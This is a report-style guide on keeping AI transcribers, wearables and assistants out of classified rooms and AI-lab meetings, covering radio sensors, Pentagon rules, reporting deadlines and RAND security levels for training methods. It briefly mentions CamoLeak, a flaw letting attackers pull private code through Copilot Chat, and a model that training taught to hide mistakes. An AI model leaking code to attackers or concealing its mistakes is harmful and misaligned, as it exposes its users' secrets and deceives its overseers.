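Random searches are better at catching people who regularly bring in a device than people who forget once. If inspectors search everyone on a random 5% of working days, someone who forgets once has a 5% chance of being caught, while someone who brings the device in every day has a 64% chance of being caught within 20 working days (1 − 0.95²⁰). However, a wearable brought in for a single afternoon can still capture a meeting.

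Anyone at Sheppard who finds a wireless device in a classified area must take control of it, call the security police and tell the commander. They must not plug it in or log into it to check what it did. They may ask the owner to stay but may not use force. These steps protect the evidence, but an AI wearable may still be listening, so everyone in the room should stop talking until someone has carried it out of earshot.

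The U.S. Navy's *NAVADMIN 169/23* (2023) treats bringing an unauthorised personal device into a SCIF as a security incident, and the owner can lose access to the room. A harsh penalty for a first mistake can discourage people from reporting it. Someone who realises at lunchtime that they have been wearing smart glasses may leave quietly, and the security officer will never learn that a microphone was in the room all morning. It makes sense to be lenient with people who report themselves promptly and strict with those who conceal a device or keep bringing one in. Sheppard keeps its inspection logs for at least two years, partly to identify repeat offenders.

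### What radio sensors can find

Phones, earbuds and most AI wearables send radio signals even when nobody is using them. A detection system uses receivers around a room to pick up these signals without sending any of its own. By comparing how a signal reaches several receivers, the system can estimate where it came from. It can often also identify the type of device from the signal and check it against a list of approved devices, such as hearing aids.

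The main limit of the sensors is that they detect transmissions, not recording. A recorder that stores sound in its own memory may transmit nothing, so a room that triggers no alarm could still contain a microphone. A phone contacts its network whether or not its microphone is on, so an alarm does not prove that a device captured anything. The sensors can therefore supplement searches but not replace them.

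Most public descriptions of the technology come from companies that sell it. Bastille (2025) says its sensors cover 100 MHz to 7.125 GHz, which includes Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and most mobile-network signals. Its technology chief, Brett Walkenhorst, promises "zero false alarms for device detection" in Military Embedded Systems' *New security standards for electronic device detection* (2024). He reasons that if a sensor has decoded a message, some wireless device must have sent it. This is true, but it doesn't show whether the device was inside the room, which a security officer needs to know. The doorway is the hardest place to judge, because the lockers beside it are full of phones. Switching those phones off helps, as does radio shielding, which the Navy requires on the walls, floors, ceilings, windows and doors of its new SCIFs.

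Epiq Solutions, a rival vendor, says the most common intrusions are personal devices that authorised staff bring in, by mistake or on purpose. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the claim is plausible because few other people can get in.

### The order that followed the Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified material on the chat service Discord for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered a 45-day review of security across the Pentagon. On 30 June he issued a memo with the resulting changes.

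Users of SCIFs and SAPFs had to certify by 30 September 2023 that they complied with the ban on electronic devices there, according to Intelligence Community News' *Implications of the SECDEF Memo of June 30, 2023*. Certification takes little effort and makes a named person responsible, but that person can only vouch for what they know.

The memo also called for "appropriate electronic device detection systems and mitigation measures" in these rooms, as quoted in PBS's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak*. It set a deadline of 30 September 2024 to "program for" these systems, which in the Pentagon means planning and budgeting for them. Installation can come years later.

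Vendors often present the date as a deadline to install. Bastille's *Electronic Device Detection Best Practices*, a webinar advertisement, warns that the compliance deadline is "rapidly approaching". Walkenhorst's article quotes the instruction correctly but then says that these facilities "must implement" continuous monitoring. He also concedes that the technology is largely new to the Pentagon and will need funding, planning and time, which supports the looser reading.

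Radio sensors would probably not have stopped Teixeira, who first copied out classified text and later took documents away. Random bag searches at exits, which the Navy ordered in its message on the memo, are better suited to a case like his. Sensors are more useful against the wearables that have become popular since.

Official evidence of progress consists mainly of individual purchases. The Space Development Agency, which buys satellites for the US military, awarded a contract for device detectors on 21 January 2025, according to SAM Daily's *WallHound Detectors* (2025). In June 2026 the Air Force announced plans to buy similar equipment for Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Its notice, reproduced in GovContractFinder's *Wireless Intrusion Detection System* (2026), cites a "mandate" of September 2023, which was the date for certification. Hill was still planning to buy detectors more than 20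 months after the planning deadline, which suggests that the deadline was not for installing them.

Neither notice gives a total for the military. Congress also seems to lack a full picture of the rooms. One section of the act that the U.S. Congress (2025) passed in December 2025 covers estimating the cost of compliance with the standard for SCIFs, and another covers planning a single accreditation system for the intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains that the estimate should cover all of those agencies' SCIFs. Both sections concern the rooms in general, not sensors, but if the government still needs this estimate, it may not know how many of its rooms have detectors either.

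### What network monitoring shows

People are allowed to carry phones outside classified rooms, so detecting one there is of very little use to the security officer. Some organisations instead monitor their network, recording which servers each computer contacts, when, and how much data passes. Encryption hides the content, although an organisation can set up its own computers, but not a visitor's laptop, so that a gateway decrypts their traffic.

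A transcriber is unlikely to trigger alarms for unusually large uploads. A video call at one to two megabits a second sends roughly 40 to 80 times as much data as the compressed audio of the same conversation, and the transcript is smaller than most photographs.

| Tool | What the organisation's network shows | Better place to look |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that joins from the vendor's servers | Nothing that stands out from the call | Participant list, and the list of applications linked to staff calendars |
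| Bot-free transcriber on a work laptop | Encrypted traffic to the vendor | List of installed programs and of those allowed to use the microphone |
| Any transcriber on a device that uses the mobile network | Nothing | Searches and agreements with visitors |
| Workplace copilot | Ordinary traffic to the office software's vendor | The copilot's audit log |

Blocking the addresses of known transcription vendors is still worthwhile, since it stops casual use on work computers and shows who tried to connect. But somebody has to keep the list up to date.

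Traffic to an approved service looks normal even when the service processes data it shouldn't. When Copilot summarises a confidential email that a policy should have kept from it, the data travels to the same company over the same kind of connection as when it summarises a harmless one. The same vendor may also host employees' private accounts, so an address alone doesn't show which account received a file. Some vendors let a customer block sign-ins to any tenant but its own, which solves this problem on managed computers.

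For a copilot, the security officer therefore has to rely on the service's own records. A useful check is to compare the audit log with each restricted project's membership list and follow up whenever Copilot opens a project file for someone not on the list.

### Why staff go around official tools

The Pentagon has studied a similar problem with messaging apps. After senators asked about Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial encrypted messenger, the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General published two reports on 2 December 2025. One of them, *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviews seven of the office's earlier reports, from 2021 to 2024, on staff who used unapproved apps for official business.

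Staff used unauthorised apps for various reasons. Some thought the apps were secure. Others used their own laptops and unauthorised video calls because they had to work from home at the start of the pandemic, when parts of the Pentagon were not ready for it. A team in Romania that moved equipment to Ukraine had neither the right communications gear nor clear guidance on what was classified. The official tools did not meet all of the regional commands' needs for working with foreign partners. In one technology office, four of the director's 11 subordinates reported a perception that people there used an unauthorised app to avoid public-records rules.

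Pentagon policy already prohibited all this, and senior leaders repeated its information security rules in several memos between 2016 and 2023. By 24 September 2025 the Pentagon had yet to complete 22 of the 48 recommendations in the seven reports.

The second report, DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), covers Hegseth's use of Signal on 15 March 2025. He was in a temporary SCIF at his home, with several secure ways to reach other officials. About two hours before the first strikes on Yemen, he used Signal on his personal phone to send the launch and strike times of US aircraft to a group of 19 people, including a journalist. Hegseth said he had judged the details to be unclassified or safe to declassify, and the inspector general accepted that he had the authority to decide this. But he still broke the rule against sending non-public information through an unapproved app.

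At Hegseth's request, staff had also connected a keyboard, mouse and monitor in his Pentagon office to his personal phone, which stayed outside. He called the arrangement compliant. The inspector general could not confirm this, because officials had removed the equipment by late April 2025. Rules that only ban devices from a room do not settle such a case, because he could use the phone from his desk. A room rule meant to cover AI assistants should apply to what people can access from inside as well as what they bring in.

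The inspector general recommends supplying an approved tool that is easy to use, allows group conversations and reaches people outside the department. The Pentagon's chief information officer partly agreed, and admitted that the current tools do not fully meet the regional commands' need to send secure messages to allies. According to MeriTalk, the 2026 defence act requires better-protected phones for senior officials.

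Hegseth's case supports stricter bans, since he had secure tools and did not use them. An approved tool also collects many conversations in one place, where a fault or an attacker can expose them together. But the ban was in force throughout the period of the seven reports, and repeating it did not solve the problem. Supplying a good tool seems more justified for most staff, who were often trying to do their jobs, while consequences probably matter more than equipment for senior officials with a communications team.

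The inspector general puts more faith in training than the evidence supports. The Hegseth report predicts that implementing and adhering to the training recommendation will eliminate violations, but this is true mainly because it assumes that people will adhere. The Pentagon also doesn't know how common the apps are. Its intelligence and security office declined to measure their use, citing legal authority and privacy, and offered to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027. The inspector general found this neither timely nor sufficient. A smaller organisation could learn more from a short anonymous survey.

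For meeting transcribers, this favours supplying an approved tool where the information is not too sensitive for one, and strictly banning transcribers in classified rooms. Before choosing the tool, the organisation should check that it works in meetings with outside partners.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

After a leak, the organisation should stop the capture, list every copy and recipient, notify the people it must, demand deletion, assess the damage and fix the cause, in that order. US rules set deadlines for some of these steps.

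The Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss, possible compromise or unauthorized disclosure* (2010) requires anyone who knows that classified information may have reached an unauthorised person to report it immediately. CustomsMobile's 2025 text of the same rule adds that the agency must inform any other US agency or foreign government whose information is involved. According to FindLaw's text, agencies must also consult their lawyers before taking formal action beyond a reprimand.

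STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2025), part of the Pentagon's inspection checklist, requires an inquiry, an investigation or both for every incident that involves classified information, and encourages a quick local solution if the inquiry has ruled out a compromise. eCFR's *Loss or possible compromise*, one agency's own regulation, explains that the agency that originated the information must be told early so that someone can assess and limit the damage.

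The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual requires contractors with classified work to begin a preliminary inquiry immediately and, if it confirms a loss or suspected compromise, to report promptly to the agency that supervises them.

Under standard contract clause 252.204-7012, a Pentagon contractor that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) must report a cyber incident affecting this information to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, and must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report. The clause defines a cyber incident as an action through computer networks that compromises information or may harm it, and it counts unintentional disclosure as a compromise. Reporting is the safer course even if the leak came from a call, though a lawyer could argue that the spoken words were never stored on one of the contractor's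 systems.

| Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Possible disclosure of classified information | Immediately |
| Contractor with classified work | Inquiry confirms a loss or suspected compromise | Promptly |
| Nuclear licensee cleared for classified information | Suspected crime, such as deliberate disclosure | One hour, with written confirmation within 30 days |
| Pentagon contractor with CUI | Cyber incident | 72 hours after discovery |

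The nuclear deadline comes from eCFR's *Reports*. In January 2025 the government also proposed a CUI clause with an eight-hour limit for contractors across all agencies, so contractors should check which wording their contracts contain.

### A planning call with a contractor's bot

Suppose a missile manufacturer holds an hour-long video call at 10:00 with a subcontractor and a Navy office. They discuss a delivery schedule and the date of a flight test, both CUI. A planner at the subcontractor has linked a consumer notetaker to his work calendar. He is ill that day, but the notetaker still joins, and the host admits everyone in the lobby at once. At 11:05 the notetaker emails a summary and a link to the transcript to all 14 people on the invitation. An engineer notices at 11:20 and rings the manufacturer's security officer.

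The notetaker bot will join next week's call too. The planner disconnects it from his calendar and switches off the link, and the host cancels the recurring invitation. Nobody deletes the recording yet, because the vendor's log of who opened it is evidence. The security officer asks the vendor to lock the file and preserve the log.

The officer should list every copy and recipient of the summary, making enquiries by phone or on an approved system. Forwarding the summary to ask colleagues whether they received it would create more copies.

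| Copy | Who can delete it | Can the manufacturer recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording, transcript and summary in the planner's account | The planner and the vendor | Yes, if the vendor confirms deletion |
| The vendor's backups | The vendor | Only when the backups expire |
| Text sent to the vendor's AI supplier | The supplier | Perhaps, but the manufacturer cannot check |
| Summaries in 14 mailboxes | Each employer's administrators | Mostly, except in private accounts |
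| Downloaded or forwarded copies | Whoever holds them | Only if the holder cooperates |
| Anything the vendor has used for training | Nobody, in practice | **No** |
| What people have read | Nobody | **No** |

The 72-hour reporting limit runs from 11:20 on Tuesday to 11:20 on Friday. The clause counts hours, not working days, so if the engineer had noticed the leak at 16:00 on a Friday, the limit would be 16:00 on Monday. The Pentagon's reporting site requires a digital certificate, which both companies should obtain in advance. The subcontractor files a report and gives the report number to the manufacturer. The manufacturer tells the Navy office that owns the schedule, and also files its own report if the leak affects its information.

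**Deletion requests.** The manufacturer writes to the vendor directly, whereas the Ontario hospital left this to the account holder. The vendor may answer only its own customer, so the planner sends the same request from his account. Both ask the vendor to delete the audio, transcript, summary, any voiceprints, backups and suppliers' copies, and to confirm this in writing with dates. They also ask whether the vendor has used the meeting for training, since its terms may not allow it to undo that training.

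If nobody can recall whether a detail was discussed, the Navy office should assume that outsiders know it. The office can move the flight test to make the leaked date useless, but changing a supplier would take much longer. It should also consider whether the summary reveals something classified when combined with public information.

If it does, or if someone made a classified remark on the call, the duty to report immediately also applies. The 14 mailboxes and the companies' mail servers then hold classified information too, and administrators need instructions from the government before cleaning them. Nobody should repeat the remark in an unclassified email to explain the problem.

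The planner was not the main cause of the leak. The host admitted a participant without checking, the subcontractor let staff link outside applications to their work calendars, and neither company had given the planner an approved way to catch up on a meeting he missed. Each of these failures needs its own correction. When the call resumes the following week with a new link, the host should check whether the bot is waiting in the lobby.

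## Applying these controls in an AI lab

If the leaked planning call had been about a new way to train an AI model, the security officer would have had few rules to follow. No contract clause sets a 72-hour reporting deadline when an AI lab loses its own training method, and no government office assesses the damage or accredits the room where people discussed it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes habits that make a lab's methods harder to protect. AI researchers value open discussion, work at home and at conferences, and may not recognise which technical details are proprietary. Few are likely to hold a government clearance.

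AI labs use AI assistants all day. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard, is written mainly for labs that are close to automating AI research, where models generate and run experiments themselves. An airman can leave an assistant in a locker, but a lab like this cannot work without one, so it has to decide what information each assistant may receive.

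### Large files and short ideas

A lab can protect its weights by making them slow to copy. In the draft standard, the weights stay in an isolated part of the lab's network, and hardware at its boundary limits how much data can leave each second. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days, even if nobody noticed the theft. As Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, this works only if the weights are much larger than the answers and results that have to cross the same boundary.

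A network limit of 100 kilobytes per second would let the 50-kilobyte transcript of an hour's meeting through in half a second. A thief would not need the lab's network, since a researcher's phone could send the transcript from the meeting room.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call training methods and similar know-how "algorithmic insights". About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can use it for every later model.

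The experts RAND consulted warned that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND's report lists 44 ways to steal training methods, six of which were not in its earlier report on model weights. Four of those six involve someone watching, listening or drawing a person into conversation. A recording pendant worn by a researcher collects the same material even if nobody plans to steal it.

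### What the security levels require of devices and conversations

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced five security levels for weights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level below it. The 2026 report keeps the same attackers and adds measures to protect training methods. The last column lists those that matter most for devices, rooms and conversations.

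| Level | Attacker it should stop | Added measures for training methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that cover training methods |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | No sensitive methods in text messages or personal email; only teams that need a method learn it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | No personal devices for research work; code words for projects; clear desks |
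| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | No phones or wearables in secure research areas; soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions; no outside AI coding assistants |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | No discussion outside approved areas; no remote work on protected methods |

The level 3 rule on personal devices mainly covers equipment that connects to research systems, so a researcher could obey it and still wear smart glasses while colleagues explain a method. The explicit ban on wearables in the room starts at level 4. No measure specifically addresses meeting transcribers. The level 2 rule against insecure channels could cover them, but a lab should name them in the rule, because staff may not think of a notetaker as a channel. The ban on outside coding assistants also starts only at level 4, so a lab at level 3 would need its own rule on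 what staff may type into them.

The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Nobody has tested the levels against real attackers. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. Some with a cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential against foreign states. The cybersecurity specialists have a point about model weights, but the intelligence specialists' experience is more relevant to protecting training methods.

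Thiergart and colleagues describe level 5 in more detail. Their task force wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft of March 2026 covers only measures that take years to prepare. Anything connected to the protected network must be in a "red zone", a space built to the US government's standards for SCIFs. Its walls must muffle speech, it may not have windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices are allowed. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

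The draft gives the lab two roles that the government would otherwise hold. First, the lab's own chief security officer accredits the space, whereas a government official must approve a contractor's SCIF. That officer may find it hard to refuse a room that the chief executive wants to use soon. Second, the lab vets its own staff instead of relying on government clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough.

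The draft's ban on wireless devices does not cover a recorder that stores sound in its own memory. The SCIF rules on portable devices would cover it, but a lab adopts only some of the SCIF standards, and its choice depends partly on whether it wants to protect training methods as well as weights. A lab that wants to protect only weights could therefore build an expensive room and leave out the rules that protect conversations.

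### What labs have disclosed

Labs do not publicly state which security level they meet, as the speaker points out in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though labs would probably stop this. RAND's level 2 for weights already requires them to stay on servers.

Anthropic announced stronger protection for its model weights in May 2025. It required two people to authorise access to them and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. These measures do little to protect a method that someone explains aloud.

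Some of OpenAI's security measures affect conversations. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted which staff could learn about sensitive algorithms and new products, kept some technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless someone approved them. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff who had joined the project could discuss it in shared offices. This keeps colleagues outside the project from overhearing, but the rule does not exclude a project member who is wearing a recorder.

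Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the newspaper's report covers meeting transcribers or AI wearables, so a reader can't tell from them whether a researcher may bring smart glasses to a project meeting. A new security officer should ask to see the internal policy.

Labs also leak information by accident. According to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code, to the public in March 2026. Limits on outgoing data do not prevent this kind of leak, because a company's ordinary publishing tools are supposed to send files out.

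### Using a rival's assistant

A researcher who asks a rival lab's assistant why training became unstable after a particular change has told that lab about the change, even if the researcher thinks of it as asking for help with a bug. The rival lab would understand the significance of such a detail, whereas a meeting transcriber's vendor probably would not.

Two disputes in autumn 2026 involved scientists who had used AI companies' tools while working on unpublished results. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on it with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that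 Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

The other dispute concerns Anthropic, which said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. CNN reported in October that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

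Nobody has shown that either company used what the scientists typed. Groups working on the same problem often reach the same answer independently, and Buckmaster complains that OpenAI heard about the work, which could have happened without the coding tool. Anthropic's reply covers training and its biology team's access, the two most obvious ways a transcript could have influenced the search, but outsiders cannot check it.

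An AI lab has more reason to worry than these scientists, because its vendor may be its closest competitor. Contract terms on training, retention and staff access help, but the lab has to trust the rival to follow them. The lab could also send all prompts to outside assistants through its own gateway, which keeps a copy. The copies would show what the lab had disclosed and when, which is usually the first question in a dispute over misuse, though they would not prove that a rival had used any of it.

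For protected projects, the lab should run the assistant on its own systems, using its own model or one with open weights, even though some researchers will lose a tool they prefer. An internal assistant that can read all the lab's code may still reveal one team's method to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention CamoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let attackers extract source code from private projects through GitHub's Copilot Chat. The lab should therefore give each protected project its own assistant, limited to that project's files and members.

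### What US law asks of labs that sell to the Pentagon

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, is a first step towards official security rules for some labs. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI systems it acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The rules will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under a Pentagon contract.

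The section covers weights, source code and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". Details of a method that researchers reveal in a meeting could therefore matter as much as a stolen file. But the section applies only to systems that the Pentagon acquires. A method for a model that the lab has not yet sold to the Pentagon would probably fall outside it, even though the method is most valuable to a rival at that stage.

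For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, so the rule could be fairly mild.

The section does not bind labs directly. The Pentagon first has to change its procurement rules or take similar action. *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the statute sets no deadline for this. The statute required only a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026.

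Congress wanted the framework to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking contractors' cybersecurity, but that programme has stalled. Its first phase began on 10 November 2025. The Pentagon suspended the second, due a year later, while a task force reviews the programme (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). Officials were still studying contractors' comments in September (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026).

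The Pentagon's chief information officer says contractors must still protect information under clause 252.204-7012, which contains the 72-hour reporting rule. A lab that handles CUI for the Pentagon must follow that clause now. The lab's own training methods are not CUI merely because they are valuable.

For now, a lab has to write its own rules for meetings, but two other measures could matter later. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) summarises an order to the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Labs without Pentagon contracts may also find that guidance useful. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that in October 2026 senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

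### A meeting of twelve about an unreleased method

Suppose a lab has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Twelve people are due to meet for an hour to decide whether to use it in the next large training run. Eight will be in the same room, two will join from the lab's other office, and two will join from home. The two at home choose the training data, so they need to know which kinds of data suit the method but not how it works.

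| Where the method could escape | Control | Cost to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and AI summaries in the meeting software | Host turns them off; one person writes short minutes on a lab computer | Absent colleagues get less detail |
| A notetaker bot | Up-to-date invitation list and a lobby | A minute or two for the host |
| A transcriber on a work laptop | Only approved programs can use the microphone; one laptop in the room, for the slides | People cannot look things up |
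| Phones, glasses, pendants and watches | Lockers outside; approved medical devices stay | About five minutes each; participants are hard to reach |
| The room's own microphones, cameras and displays | Wired equipment that the lab manages, with a switch that cuts the microphone | Buying and checking the equipment |
| Remote participants' homes | Nobody hears the full method at home | Travel to an office, or a smaller part in the meeting |
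| Slides and whiteboard | No photographs; someone wipes the board; slides omit settings that the decision does not require | Harder to check details afterwards |
| AI assistants used to prepare or follow up | Only the project's own assistant | Some people lose a better tool |
| What participants repeat afterwards | Invite only people who need the method | Fewer people can spot a mistake |

Participants joining from home are the hardest to deal with, because the lab cannot check who or what else is listening. At the 5% rate assumed earlier for unapproved recorders, a meeting of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one recorder. Device lockers for the eight people in the main room reduce this to 19%, all of it from the four remote participants. If the two in the other office also use a device-free room, the chance falls to about 10%, all of it from the two at home.

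The lab can then split the meeting. The ten people in the two offices discuss the full method over the lab's own equipment for the first 40 minutes, and the two at home join by ordinary call for the last 20 to hear which data suit the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar solution in an invented case, in which a researcher who chooses training data asks for another team's recipe. At level 2, the team leader gives her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data and keeps the recipe itself within the team.

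The rule on photographs and whiteboards is reasonable because looking is an effective way to steal information, and smart glasses can also record what the wearer sees. The RAND report cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91% of their attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

Few meetings need all these controls. If 12 people each lose five minutes at the lockers, that takes an hour of working time per meeting. For 200 meetings a week, that would be 200 hours, or five full-time jobs, compared with ten hours for only the ten meetings that discuss a complete method.

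A meeting belongs in a device-free room if a competent rival could use what was said without seeing any files, and if the information would still be valuable in several months. A complete training recipe meets both conditions. So does a list of expensive experiments that failed, since a rival could avoid repeating them. Discussions about debugging a data centre or planning a feature that customers will see next week usually don't meet both. For those meetings, the lab can offer a transcriber that runs on its own servers, so that staff have no reason to bring their own.

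### The cost to research and safety

Many researchers would object that these rules slow down the work they are meant to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that the burden becomes noticeable at level 3 and that levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how a lab operates. They also let a lab choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for training methods. Of their 20 experts, only one was listed under AI research and one under AI safety, so the people who would bear most of the burden had little say in the estimates.

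Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, to show what a thief could gain. Someone who had stolen the method early could have made every later model more useful and better behaved. But its inventors published it, so researchers elsewhere could use it and study its faults. A lab that had kept it secret would have protected its lead but left other companies' models worse aligned with what people want.

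Small groups in a lab can miss problems that an outsider would notice, and a safety researcher who is kept out of a meeting cannot object to the training run discussed there. Adding one safety researcher to each protected project seems worth the extra risk of a leak. RAND's level 2 also includes protection for staff who report security concerns, and a lab should extend that protection to staff who report safety concerns.

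The case for secrecy is strongest for methods that make a dangerous ability cheap to acquire. Some techniques for improving a finished model cost so little that a small team could apply them to a publicly available model, and the lab cannot withdraw a method once others know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh a method's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

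Labs can reduce the conflict between secrecy and sharing safety findings by separating those findings from training recipes. A lab can withhold the settings that made its model efficient and still warn others that a certain kind of training taught the model to hide mistakes. The security officer should set a deadline for reviewing such warnings, perhaps five working days, and name a senior researcher to make the decision if the reviewers miss the deadline. Otherwise staff may send urgent warnings from their own phones.
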